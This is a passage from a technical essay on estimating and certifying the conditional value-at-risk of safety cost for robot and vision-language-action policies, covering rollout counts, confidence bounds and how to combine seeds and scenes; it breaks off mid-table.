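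In simulation on flat ground, the car rolled over 69 times during training, compared with 273 times for a method with a Lagrange multiplier. Its final speed was also higher, at 6.8 metres per second compared with 5.9. Without the gradual speed limit, it rolled over 108 times. The real car failed twice, compared with four times for a standard algorithm, and lapped faster. In the simulations, targeting roughly the worst tenth of outcomes gave more speed and fewer failures than ignoring risk, but targeting the worst twentieth or less made the car much slower. Stachowicz and Levine counted failures during training, so their results don't measure the cost tail of the finished policy.

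A real four-legged robot showed the same trade-off after training. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained policies to maximise mean return with a constraint on the CVaR of return, using tail masses (α) from 0.05 to 0.75. They tested the policies in eight simulated conditions that differed from training. The policy with α = 0.05 had nearly twice the mean and tail return of an ordinary policy when sensors drifted or commands arrived late. The policy with α = 0.25 did best when friction changed, and the ordinary policy did best on a slope.

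On the real robot, all policies succeeded on flat ground. The other results were mixed:

| Policy | Success on a ramp | Success on turf with hidden cones |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 55% | 85% |
| α = 0.25 | 70% | 60% |
| Ordinary | 30% | 55% |

The most cautious policy sometimes stopped on the ramp instead of climbing it. Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per setting, but a success rate of 70% isn't possible with 15 trials. Even with 20 trials, the difference between 85% and 55% on turf could be due to chance.

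Zeng and Dixit also let the robot choose among the three policies as it walked, based on its average reward. On turf it soon stopped choosing α = 0.05, the policy that had kept it upright most often, because the other two earned more reward per second. They list this as a limitation. It is a practical example of how a mean can obscure a difference in safety, although they measured falls and reward, not safety cost.

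### What is known about VLA policies

No one seems to have published a CVaR of episodic safety cost for a vision-language-action policy. The SafeVLA histogram comes closest because its maxima allow rough bounds. Tetteh and Fleming used compact numerical observations and a single cost signal, and they list camera images and several simultaneous constraints as untested.

The results in *ShieldVLA* also give bounds on CVaR at α = 0.1 for its wheeled robot. In the four environments where success requires zero violations, the lower bound is the figure calculated earlier, which is the mean cost divided by the share of runs that could have had any cost. The upper bound is ten times the mean cost.

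| Environment | CVaR range, ShieldVLA | CVaR range, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot among obstacles | 15 to 69 | 22 to 146 |
| Household navigation | 4.5 to 14 | 4.4 to 18 |
| Household fetching | 11 to 55 | 14 to 90 |
| Robot arm reaching past a cylinder | 6 to 35 | 20 to 134 |

In every row, ShieldVLA has the lower mean, but the ranges overlap. The published figures can't show which method has the smaller tail.

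Some evidence suggests that VLA policies may resemble the navigation policies more than the runners. ShieldVLA succeeded without a violation in 45% to 68% of runs in these environments. Lyu and colleagues reported exact results for four policies, the best of which succeeded without a violation in 42% of runs. Both results count any violation as unsafe, which is stricter than a budget of 25. When Lyu and colleagues added hazards and reduced clearances, safe success fell and mean cost rose for all five models they tested.

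They also found that more capable policies were safer. Violations occurred in 12.5% of the strongest policy's successful runs and 37.5% of the weakest's. Four policies are too few to establish a trend, but if the pattern holds more widely, better general training might shrink the tail, which penalties have failed to do.

Current VLA training doesn't usually target the tail. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, lists explicit constraints, safety-aware reward shaping and the removal of unsafe behaviour after training among the main approaches. Some of the components needed to target the tail already exist. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) trains a network to predict a whole distribution of future task returns for a VLA policy, then reduces it to its mean. Engineers could train a similar network on safety cost and average the worst outcomes instead. *RAMAC* (2025) passes a CVaR signal back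 through diffusion and flow policies, which generate actions by refining random noise, as several VLA models do. It learns from recorded data and uses the CVaR of reward, so it is still unclear whether it would help with safety cost.

### An experiment that would settle more

The easiest first step is to publish the safety cost of each run, which evaluations of VLA policies already produce. Anyone could then calculate CVaR without any new training. With the 200 runs per policy in *ShieldVLA*, the tail at α = 0.1 would contain 20 runs.

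Finding out whether training can shrink that tail requires a controlled comparison. Engineers could train one pretrained VLA policy in one set of household scenes under each of two cost rules. The first would add cost when the robot's arm moves above a speed limit, as in the locomotion tasks, and the second when the robot enters a hazard zone, as in the navigation tasks. For each rule, they would train with several limits on mean cost and with a CVaR penalty, use several seeds, and compare policies with similar success rates.

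If the tail stayed within budget under the speed rule but not under the hazard rule, the kind of cost would explain Tetteh and Fleming's contrast better than the kind of robot. If it stayed within budget under both, their navigation policies may have fallen short because they lacked pretrained skills. If it exceeded the budget under both, that would suggest a difficulty specific to VLA policies, such as judging distances from camera images.

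As a further check on the hazard rule, a planner with a complete map of each scene should look, before training, for a route that finishes the task within budget. If more than a tenth of the scenes have no such route, no policy can finish every task and be tail-safe at α = 0.1, and the engineers would have to change the scenes or the budget before blaming the training method.

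## How many rollouts a tail figure needs

Most of the measured CVaR figures so far come from 100 rollouts per policy, so each one averages the ten worst runs. Whether ten runs are enough depends on what the figure is for. A researcher comparing two training methods needs a *stable estimate*, which would come out nearly the same if someone repeated the test. An engineer approving a robot needs a *guaranteed bound*, an upper limit on the true CVaR that is wrong at most, say, 5% of the time. A bound usually takes many more runs than an estimate.

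### How much the estimate varies

The error of a CVaR estimate can be worked out from an identity that Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, use in a proof. For continuous costs, with q the true quantile at level 1 − α, they write the estimate from n runs as

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha}=q+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(C_i-q,\,0)+e_n$$

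The remainder e_n comes from estimating q and shrinks faster than the other errors as n grows. The rest is an ordinary average of n independent terms, so its variance is the variance of one term divided by n.

Each term depends on the excess of a run's cost over q. The excess is zero in a fraction 1 − α of runs and averages CVaR − q in the rest. Its mean is therefore α(CVaR − q), and its mean square is α[Var(C | tail) + (CVaR − q)²], where Var(C | tail) is the variance of cost among the worst runs. Subtracting the square of the mean and dividing by α²n gives

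$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha}\big)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(C\mid\text{tail})+(1-\alpha)(\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}-q)^2}{\alpha n}$$

The first part is the usual error from averaging αn runs. The second part arises because the evaluator doesn't know the quantile, and the number of runs beyond it changes from test to test. The standard error of the ten worst costs leaves out this second part. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010), a review of methods for financial losses, warns that treating the quantile as known underestimates the error.

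Suppose costs follow an exponential distribution with mean μ. The excess over any quantile then also has mean μ and variance μ², so the second part of the formula nearly doubles the variance at α = 0.1. CVaR is μ(1 + ln(1/α)), and its relative standard error is

$$\frac{1}{1+\ln(1/\alpha)}\sqrt{\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha n}}$$

The table shows how many runs are needed to bring this down to 5%. The last column repeats the calculation for a heavier tail, in which the share of runs above a given cost falls by a factor of 5.7 each time that cost doubles (a Pareto distribution with exponent 2.5).

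| Summary | Runs needed, exponential costs | Runs needed, heavier tail |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 400 | 320 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 700 | 3,800 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 980 | 7,600 |
| CVaR at α = 0.01 | 2,500 | 38,000 |

With exponential costs, estimating CVaR at α = 0.1 takes less than twice as many runs as estimating the mean, although CVaR averages only the worst tenth of them. One reason is that CVaR is 3.3 times as large as the mean here, so a 5% error in CVaR is 3.3 times as large in absolute terms. With the heavier tail, a few very high-cost runs dominate the tail average, and CVaR needs more than ten times as many runs as the mean.

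The formula fails for even heavier tails, because the variance is infinite when the Pareto exponent is 2 or less. At 1 or less, the mean is infinite too, so CVaR does not exist. A rollout's total cost can't be that extreme if each step has a maximum cost and the rollout has a time limit. The total can still be heavy-tailed up to its maximum, and *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) reports smaller errors in such cases from fitting a model to the largest values.

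For the 100-run tests by Tetteh and Fleming, the exponential formula gives a relative standard error of 13%. That is precise enough to reject the navigation policies whose tails were more than four times the budget, but not for their two-legged walker, where one training seed out of five had a CVaR of 28.3 against a budget of 25. The standard error for that seed is 3.7, so its CVaR is less than one standard error over the budget, and the same policy might well pass a second test.

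Comparing two policies takes more runs than a rough estimate of either. Suppose both have exponential costs and one policy's costs are 20% lower on average. An evaluator needs about 320 runs of each policy when comparing means, and about 560 when comparing CVaRs at α = 0.1, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### A disaster in one run out of a hundred

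The formula describes how estimates vary over many tests. An evaluator usually has one test, which may contain no trace of the problem.

Suppose 1% of a policy's runs cost 1,000 and the rest cost nothing. Its mean cost is 10, and its true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100, four times the budget of 25. In a test of 100 runs, each disaster adds 100 to the estimated CVaR:

| Disasters in 100 runs | Probability | Estimated CVaR |
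|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 100 |
| 2 or more | 26% | 200 or more |

More than a third of such tests would give a perfect score to a policy that is far from safe in the tail. The standard error is 99.5, almost as large as the CVaR, and reducing it to 5% of the CVaR would take 39,600 runs. Estimating the mean to the same relative precision would take just as many, because the CVaR here is ten times the mean.

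More runs make a false pass less likely, but not steadily. The policy passes 5% of the time with 300 runs and 9% of the time with exactly 400. With 400 runs, the tail contains 40 runs, so a single disaster gives an estimated CVaR of exactly 25. The policy still passes because the definition of tail-safe allows a CVaR equal to the budget.

Many researchers would use the *bootstrap* to calculate an error bar. A computer draws 100 runs at random from the 100 measured ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the CVaR. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results serve as a confidence interval. The method is convenient because it needs no formula, but a resample can't contain a cost higher than the highest one in the test.

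For the policy above, a test without a disaster gives a bootstrap interval from 0 to 0, and a test with exactly one gives an interval from 0 to 300. Over many tests, the 95% interval contains the true value of 100 only 63% of the time. Drawing more resamples does not help, because they all come from the same data. The interval is also narrowest when the evaluator most needs a warning, after a test in which no disaster occurred.

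### An upper limit on a quantile

Vincent and colleagues (*IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, 2024) derive upper limits on the mean, quantiles, CVaR and failure rates that hold for any cost distribution and any number of runs. The limits require independent runs and a simulator that matches the conditions the robot will meet.

Their limit on a quantile is one of the measured costs. To find out which, sort the n costs from smallest to largest. The k-th smallest cost can lie below the true quantile at level 1 − α only if at least k runs came in below that quantile. Each run does so with probability at most 1 − α, so the binomial distribution gives the chance of this happening. The evaluator picks the smallest k for which

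$$\mathrm{Bin}(k-1;\,n,\,1-\alpha)\ge 1-\delta$$

where Bin(j; n, p) is the probability of at most j successes in n trials that each succeed with probability p, and δ is the accepted chance of error.

For 100 runs, α = 0.1 and 95% confidence, k is 96, so the fifth-highest cost is the upper limit on the 90% quantile. With fewer runs, the limit moves closer to the highest cost and eventually reaches it. With too few runs, even the highest cost is not a valid limit, because the chance that all n runs fall below the quantile, (1 − α)ⁿ, is above 5%. That chance first drops below 5% at 29 runs for the 90% quantile, 59 for the 95% quantile and 299 for the 99% quantile.

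It also takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster from the policy above. If 29 runs contain no disaster, they give the correct 90% quantile of 0, even though the policy's CVaR is 100.

These minimum numbers assume that no run exceeds the budget. With 29 runs, an evaluator can confirm that at most 10% of a policy's runs exceed the budget only if none of the 29 do. A policy that goes over budget in 5% of its runs, half the allowed rate, would fail that test 77% of the time. With 240 runs, the evaluator can allow up to 16 over budget, and the same policy passes about 90% of the time. A developer who expects some violations should therefore plan for several times the minimum.

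Vincent and colleagues measured this trade-off on a simulated four-legged robot, the MuJoCo Ant. They required its body to stay within a height range in at least 70% of runs, and accepted a 20% risk of approving a policy that fell short. For each of 20 randomly generated action sequences, they repeated a ten-run test 1,000 times. The approval rates closely followed the binomial prediction, and no inadequate policy passed more than 20% of the time. The guarantee does not limit how often the test rejects an adequate policy. By the same formula, a ten-run test allows only one failure, so it rejects a policy that truly fails 10% of the time in 26% of tests.

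### An upper limit on CVaR

CVaR depends on the whole tail, so its limit requires a bound on every quantile in the tail at once. Vincent and colleagues obtain one in four steps:

1. Plot the fraction of measured runs that cost c or less, for every c. The curve rises from 0 to 1.
2. Lower the whole curve by a margin ε. A classical result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, guarantees with probability 1 − δ that the true curve is nowhere below the lowered one if

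$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

3. The lowered curve stops at 1 − ε, so a share ε of the probability is missing. Assign it to the ceiling b, the highest cost a run could possibly have.
4. Calculate the CVaR of this pessimistic distribution.

The result is

$$\overline{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha}=\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big[\varepsilon b+\Big(\frac{k}{n}-\varepsilon-(1-\alpha)\Big)C_{(k)}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n}C_{(i)}\Big]$$

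where k is the smallest index that keeps the factor in front of C₍ₖ₎ from being negative. In effect, the tail first receives a share ε of imaginary runs that cost b, and the costliest measured runs fill the remaining α − ε. Vincent and colleagues note that Thomas and Learned-Miller had published an equivalent bound in 2019, in a less simple form.

When ε is as large as α, imaginary runs fill the whole tail. The limit is then b, which everyone knew before the test. At 95% confidence, the number of runs needed to avoid this grows with the square of 1/α:

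| Tail | Runs before the quantile has a limit | Runs before the CVaR limit can fall below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 29 | 150 |
| Worst 5% | 59 | 600 |
| Worst 1% | 299 | 14,979 |

With this method, a 100-run test therefore gives no information about CVaR at α = 0.1, whatever the measured costs. With 200 runs, ε is 0.087. If all 200 runs had zero cost and the cost ceiling were 1,000, the upper limit on CVaR would still be 865.

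Vincent and colleagues checked the limits on simulated robots with much milder settings, the worst 30% of runs and 80% confidence, where the quantile limit needs only 5 runs and the CVaR limit only 9. They calculated each limit from 100 runs, repeated this 1,000 times with fresh runs, and compared the results with a value estimated from 10,000 runs. All four kinds of limit held at least 80% of the time, as the confidence level requires. The quantile and failure-rate limits were close to the true values, while the limits on the mean (for the Ant) and CVaR (for a simulated swimmer) were looser. In the tests of the mean, quantile and CVaR, cost was negative task reward over 20 steps, which lacks the many zeros and rare large totals that make safety costs difficult to measure.

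### Why CVaR needs a ceiling

The method requires one upper bound, the ceiling, to calculate another. Vincent and colleagues point out that CVaR needs a ceiling for the same reason the mean does, which is that a test can miss a rare run of enormous cost. If one run in a million costs a billion, a test of 1,000 runs has a 99.9% chance of missing it, yet such runs could add 10,000 to CVaR at α = 0.1 while barely moving the 90% quantile.

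Engineers can calculate a ceiling on an episode's cost by multiplying the highest possible cost of one step by the number of steps. A task with 1,000 steps and a cost of at most 1 per step has a ceiling of 1,000. The ceiling is higher if a robot can break several rules in the same step. If the cost per step has no natural maximum, engineers can clip it, but the guarantee then excludes any harm beyond the clipping point.

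Statisticians can replace the ceiling with other assumptions about the tail. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives error bounds for quantiles with no condition on the tail, but its CVaR bounds exclude heavy tails. Prashanth and colleagues later allowed heavy tails, provided the evaluator can bound a moment of the cost distribution, such as the average squared cost. Their estimator discards any cost above a cutoff that rises with the number of runs. This makes the estimate steadier, but it drops the runs an engineer most wants to keep in a safety test.

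For both light-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions, the chance of an error of a given size falls exponentially with the number of runs, which is reassuring for someone designing an algorithm. But the formulas contain constants that depend on the unknown distribution, so an evaluator can't use them to calculate a limit for a particular robot.

### Two ways to certify a perfect test

Suppose an engineer wants 95% confidence that a policy is tail-safe, with a CVaR of at most 25 at α = 0.1 and a cost ceiling of 1,000. The answers below give the number of rollouts the test needs if every rollout has zero safety cost. They are calculated from the published formulas and do not appear in the papers.

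The measured costs add nothing to the CVaR limit above, so it equals εb/α. Lowering it to 25 requires ε = 0.0025, which takes about 239,700 runs.

The other way is to bound how often the policy has any cost at all. After n runs without a single cost, the exact 95% upper limit on the share of costly runs is

$$\bar p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If p̄ is at most α, CVaR is at most p̄b/α, even if every costly run reaches the ceiling. This bound is 25 when p̄ is 0.25%, and getting p̄ that low takes 1,197 runs.

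| Runs, all with zero cost | Upper limit from the CVaR formula | Upper limit from counting costly runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 295 |
| 200 | 865 | 149 |
| 1,197 | 354 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 122 | 3 |
| 239,700 | 25 | 0.1 |

The two-hundredfold difference comes from the margin ε, which has to cover the whole cost curve, including the middle, where a measured fraction is least certain. If the true fraction is one half, a test of 1,000 runs can easily be off by 3 percentage points. The uncertainty is far smaller near 0% or 100%, so the limit from counting costly runs shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while ε shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Halving the ceiling halves the number of runs needed for counting and quarters the number needed for the CVaR formula.

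Counting treats a run with a cost of 1 as if its cost might have been 1,000, so a single slightly costly run would raise the requirement from 1,197 runs to about 1,900. A policy with a cost of 10 in every run could never pass, even though it is tail-safe.

Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, give a method that avoids this problem. It uses only the highest measured cost, M, and the ceiling. With 95% confidence, a new run exceeds M with probability at most p̄, the same number as above. They combine this with the minimisation formula for CVaR from Rockafellar and Uryasev, and for p̄ below α the result simplifies to

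$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\le M+\frac{\bar p}{\alpha}\,(b-M)$$

When every run has zero safety cost, M is 0 and 1,197 runs are again needed. For the policy whose safety cost is always 10, the limit reaches 25 after 1,976 runs.

Akella and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of three wheeled robots that had to reach their goals within 30 seconds while staying at least 15 centimetres apart. They chose p̄ = 0.02 and 95% confidence, which requires 149 runs. With α = 0.1, the method then assigns the ceiling cost to a fifth of the tail and the highest measured cost to the rest. They repeated the test 50 times, and all 50 limits were above the CVaR they had estimated from 20,000 runs. If each limit had exactly a 95% chance of being above the CVaR, all 50 would be above it in only 8% of such experiments, so the limits are probably more cautious than necessary.

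Vincent and colleagues compared the two CVaR limits on the simulated swimmer and found their own tighter. They say this need not hold in general, and the perfect test above is a strong counterexample. For the swimmer, their formula puts 30% of the tail at the ceiling, while the method of Akella and colleagues puts 5% there and the rest at the highest measured cost. Vincent's formula is tighter when the ceiling is close to costs that actually occur, as it was for the swimmer, because it uses the milder runs in the tail. Akella's method is tighter when the ceiling is far away. For 10,000 runs with exponential costs of mean 10 and a ceiling of 1,000, Vincent's limit is about 152 and Akella's is about 101, both far above the true CVaR of 33.

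A third error bound, from *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020), may suit safety costs better because it scales with the CVaR itself instead of the full range of costs, so the error is small when the tail is small. The paper notes that the bound isn't immediately useful for computation, because the unknown CVaR appears on both sides of the inequality. The inequality can still be solved for the CVaR. For the perfect test, this gives about 4,700 runs, four times as many as counting needs but about a fiftieth of what the first CVaR formula needs.

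So the requirement of a quarter of a million runs comes more from a particular formula than from CVaR itself. Roughly 1,200 runs are feasible in a simulator, but that is still twelve times the usual 100, and it is enough only for a policy that incurs no cost in any of them. For the running policies with a measured CVaR of 0 in 100 runs, the best of these methods can guarantee only that the true CVaR is below 295.

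### Choosing the safest of several policies

Developers often test many versions of a policy and deploy the one with the best result, which weakens any guarantee attached to that result. Vincent and colleagues illustrate this with 100 identical policies. Each gets its own test and upper limit, and the limits differ only by luck. The lowest limit comes from the luckiest test, so it is much more likely than the others to be too low.

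If each limit holds with probability 1 − δ and the tests are independent, the lowest of m limits is only guaranteed to hold with probability (1 − δ)ᵐ. For 20 policies and 95% confidence, that is 36%. The remedy is to calculate each limit with a smaller error rate:

$$\bar\delta=1-(1-\delta)^{1/m}$$

For a comparison of 20 policies, δ̄ is 0.26% instead of 5%. The minimum number of runs per policy rises from 29 to 57 for a limit on the 90% quantile, and from 1,197 to 2,384 for the perfect test by counting. It only about doubles because it depends on the logarithm of the error rate.

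Vincent and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated robot hand turning over an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They prepared 20 fixed plans, ran each 30 times, and chose the plan with the lowest upper limit on its 70% cost quantile. At 80% confidence, the uncorrected limit is the seventh-highest of a plan's 30 costs, and the correction raises it to the fourth-highest. Over 500 repetitions, the corrected limit on the chosen plan held at least 80% of the time, while the uncorrected limit held less than 80% of the time. Vincent and colleagues point out that Akella and colleagues, who also propose searching for the policy with the lowest limit, omit this correction.

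Many laboratories run every policy in the same set of scenes to make the comparison fairer. The tests are then not independent, so Vincent and colleagues recommend dividing δ by the number of policies instead. For 20 policies this gives 0.25%, which is almost the same, and the minimum for the 90% quantile stays at 57 runs. The correction has to cover every version the developer considered, including those left out of the results table. Tetteh and Fleming's search for the best training budget would need this correction too.

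### Thirty runs on a real arm

Physical tests use far fewer runs than simulated ones. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language-action policies on a real Franka arm, with 30 runs per condition. In one task, the arm had to remove an object from crowded tableware without dropping or knocking over anything. The first runs used a fixed arrangement that matched the one in training. Later runs changed the target object's appearance (15 runs) or moved the objects (another 15). An operator judged whether each run was safe.

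| Policy | Unsafe runs, familiar arrangement | Unsafe runs, changed target or positions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| π0 | 0 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 4 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

If none of 30 runs is unsafe, the exact formula gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 9.5% on the true rate of unsafe runs, a figure that Peng and colleagues do not give. If unsafe runs can reach the cost ceiling, CVaR at α = 0.1 could then be as high as 95% of that ceiling, so 30 safe runs barely constrain the estimate of the tail.

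The familiar arrangement doesn't clearly separate the three policies either. If GR00T N1.6 and π0.5 were equally unsafe, all four unsafe runs would come from the same policy 11% of the time.

The 9.5% limit applies only to further runs in the same arrangement. The second column shows that more than half the runs were unsafe once the arrangement or the target changed. More runs with the original arrangement and target would have lowered the limit without revealing this risk.

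Lowering it to 1% would take 299 clean runs, or about ten hours of robot time at two minutes a run. If one run were unsafe, it would take 473 runs in total. Certifying a CVaR of 25 under the conditions of the perfect test would take 40 hours by counting costly runs and 333 days by the CVaR formula.

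## Combining training seeds and scenes

The bounds in the previous section assume independent runs of one policy, but published tests usually mix several policies and repeat the same few scenes. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026), for example, tests each policy design on the LIBERO tabletop tasks with three training seeds, ten tasks per suite and 50 rollouts per task, for a total of 1,500 rollouts per suite from three different policies. Calculating a CVaR requires first deciding which of those runs belong in the same sorted list.

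Rollouts from a single trained policy are enough for a buyer who will install only that policy. But a researcher who recommends a training method needs to know what the next training run is likely to produce, so each training seed counts as one observation.

Suppose a method produces three policies, with safety costs of 0, 0 and 60 in every run. With a budget of 25, the verdict depends on how the researcher combines them:

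| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three CVaRs | 20 | Pass |
| CVaR of all runs pooled | 60 | Fail |
| CVaR of the worst seed | 60 | Fail |

The average of 20 is the expected CVaR of a policy picked at random from the three, although none of them has that CVaR. The pooled figure is 60 because a third of all runs cost 60, so the worst tenth consists entirely of such runs. It describes a fleet in which each robot uses a randomly chosen policy. Companies more often train one policy and copy it to every robot. If the three seeds are typical, a company that does this has a one-in-three chance that every run of its fleet costs 60. None of the three figures shows that chance, so a results table should also give the number of seeds that failed.

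### Why pooling never lowers the tail

Take the worst tenth of each seed's runs. If every seed has the same number of runs, these make up a tenth of the pool, and their average cost is the average of the per-seed CVaRs. The pooled CVaR averages the *costliest* tenth of the pool, so it can't be lower. Tselishchev (2019), in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall*, proves this for any weights:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(\text{pool})\ \ge\ \sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C_j)$$

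where w_j is seed j's share of the pool. The two sides are equal when all the seeds have the same quantile at level 1 − α. The proof also shows that the pooled tail consists of the worst fraction a_j of each seed's runs, and that the weighted average of these fractions is α. In the example the fractions are 0, 0 and 30%.

The pooled CVaR can be lower than the worst seed's. If one seed in twenty had a cost of 60, that seed's runs would fill half of the pooled tail and the pooled CVaR would be 30.

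The pooled CVaR can also be higher than every seed's. Suppose one policy has a cost of 25 in every run, and another has a cost of 250 in 1% of runs and zero otherwise. Each has a CVaR of 25 at α = 0.1 and is tail-safe. Pooled equally, they have a CVaR of 36.25, calculated as for the crowded and clear corridors in the section on averaging the worst runs. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) gives a similar example with continuous distributions. A pool can therefore fail even when every policy in it passes, so pooling is a poor way to check whether a method reliably produces tail-safe policies.

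### Requiring every seed to pass

Tetteh and Fleming report the average of the per-seed CVaRs in their tables, but they call a method safe only if every seed is tail-safe. The average can hide large differences between seeds. With only three seeds and no negative CVaRs, the mean and standard deviation sometimes nearly determine the individual values. On the Hopper task, SAC-Lagrangian has a mean CVaR of 97 and a standard deviation of 137, which is possible only if two seeds have CVaRs of 2 or less and the third is at about 290. PPO-Lagrangian has a mean and standard deviation of 18 on the same task, so one seed has a CVaR between 41 and 45 and the other two are within budget.

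The rule that every seed must pass becomes harder to satisfy as researchers add seeds. If each training run has an 80% chance of producing a tail-safe policy, three seeds will all pass 51% of the time, and five seeds will all pass 33% of the time. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated their own algorithm on five seeds for Walker2d and three for the other tasks. One of the Walker2d seeds failed. If they had picked three of those five at random, all three would have passed 40% of the time.

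Passing on four of five seeds is about as strong evidence for a method as passing on three of three. The 95% lower confidence limit on the pass rate is 34% for four of five and 37% for three of three, yet the rule fails the first result and passes the second. To show with 95% confidence that at least 80% of training runs produce a tail-safe policy, a researcher needs 14 seeds without a failure. Fixing the number of seeds in advance and reporting how many passed would be fairer.

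A strict rule also doesn't account for how badly a seed fails. PPO-Lagrangian fails on the Ant task, but its mean of 15 and standard deviation of 8 put the worst seed below 28. With 100 runs, nobody can reliably distinguish that from a CVaR of 25. Under the rule, the Ant failure counts the same as the Hopper seed at 290. Tetteh and Fleming plot every seed's CVaR for the locomotion tasks, so readers can see the difference there.

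### Risk during training and after it

Chan and colleagues, whose measures of risk across training runs and across rollouts appear in the first section, also apply CVaR across time. They record performance at regular intervals during training and average the worst drops from one evaluation to the next. A second version uses the drop from the best performance so far, so it also detects a slow decline. These measures matter for a robot that learns in a real building, where a sudden drop in performance could cause damage, but they don't measure the risk of the finished policy.

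Chan and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 30 times per task on simulated robots and ran every final policy 30 times. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance but did relatively poorly on the measures of variation and risk across rollouts. The results combine several tasks by converting scores to rankings, so they can't be compared with a cost budget. For confidence intervals on risk across training runs, Chan and colleagues resample whole runs, because points within a run are not independent evidence about the method.

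In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) apply the rollout measure to software agents that defend a simulated computer network. They train 25 agents per setting, run each for 1,000 episodes, and average the agents' results for the worst 5% of episodes.

One setting has 50 machines, and the agent moves before the attacker. When agents were rewarded for keeping every machine uncompromised, 23 of the 25 agents had zero compromised machines. The average across all 25 was 1.36, so the other two must have averaged 17 compromised machines.

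The published averages imply that the averaged worst-5% figure for this setting was at most about 1.4, hardly above the mean, because each agent behaved much the same from one episode to the next. Pooling the episodes would give a figure of at least 17, because the two bad agents supply 8% of all episodes, enough to fill the worst 5%. A reader who saw only the averaged figure would conclude that the method carries little risk, although 2 of its 25 training runs produced a bad defender.

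### Ten scenes run a hundred times

Scenes raise the same problem within a single policy. Suppose again that policy B's costly runs all come from a tenth of the possible scenes. An evaluator picks ten scenes at random and runs each 100 times. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten is dangerous, in which case all 1,000 runs have zero safety cost. The formula for independent runs would then give a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the share of costly runs, although the true share is 10%. The evaluator has seen only ten independent scenes, and ten safe scenes give an upper limit of 26% on the share of dangerous ones.

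Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, work out how repeated runs and new scenes affect the precision of an average. They generate random arrangements of IKEA shelving that different laboratories can rebuild, and score whether a robot completes tasks such as opening a drawer. The same reasoning applies to mean safety cost. With K scenes and J runs in each,

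$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar C)=\frac{1}{K}\Big(\sigma^2_{\text{scene}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{J}\Big)$$

where σ_scene is the standard deviation of the scenes' true mean costs and σ_run is the typical standard deviation between runs of the same scene. More runs per scene reduce only the second term, so the variance never falls below σ²_scene/K.

Training seeds add another level. For m seeds, each tested in its own K scenes, *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives

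$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar C)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{scene}}}{mK}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{mKJ}$$

Suppose the standard deviations are 5 between seeds, 10 between scenes and 20 between runs, and that an evaluator tests three seeds in ten scenes each, with 50 runs per scene. The standard error of the mean is 3.5. Treating the 1,500 runs as independent would give 0.6.

Many laboratories use the same scenes for every seed. The middle term is then σ²_scene/K, and the standard error rises to 4.3. Tetteh and Fleming do this, so their three seeds give 300 runs but only 100 layouts. They run each layout once per policy, which is sensible because a repeat with the same layout and the policy's random action sampling turned off would probably add little.

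A standard deviation across three "seeds" may not include any variation from the choice of scenes. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), a seed sets the randomness of the simulator and the policy's action sampling, while the scenes stay the same. According to the benchmark's documentation, measuring uncertainty about the scenes would require resampling them, which is left for a later release.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes a bootstrap for AI agents that operate computers. It resamples whole scenarios first, then the runs within each chosen scenario.

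Suppose one of the ten tested scenes is dangerous for policy B. Resampling all 1,000 runs as if they were independent gives a 95% interval for CVaR at α = 0.1 of about 82 to 100. Resampling by scene gives 0 to 100, because 35% of the resamples leave out the dangerous scene. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty from testing only ten scenes, though neither method helps if the test included no dangerous scenes.

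### Comparing policies in the same scenes

Shared scenes make it harder to estimate a method's average cost, but they make comparisons between policies easier. If a scene is difficult for both policies, its difficulty cancels when the evaluator subtracts one cost from the other. Gläßer and colleagues give the variance of the difference between two means when a fraction p of the scenes is shared:

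$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar C_1-\bar C_2)=\frac{2}{K}\Big[(1-p)\,\sigma^2_{\text{scene}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{J}\Big]$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 20 between scenes and 10 between runs of a scene. The table shows how many scenes each policy needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 in mean cost, at the 5% significance level.

| Scenes in common | Scenes needed, one run each | Scenes needed, ten runs each |
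|---|---|---|
| None | 314 | 258 |
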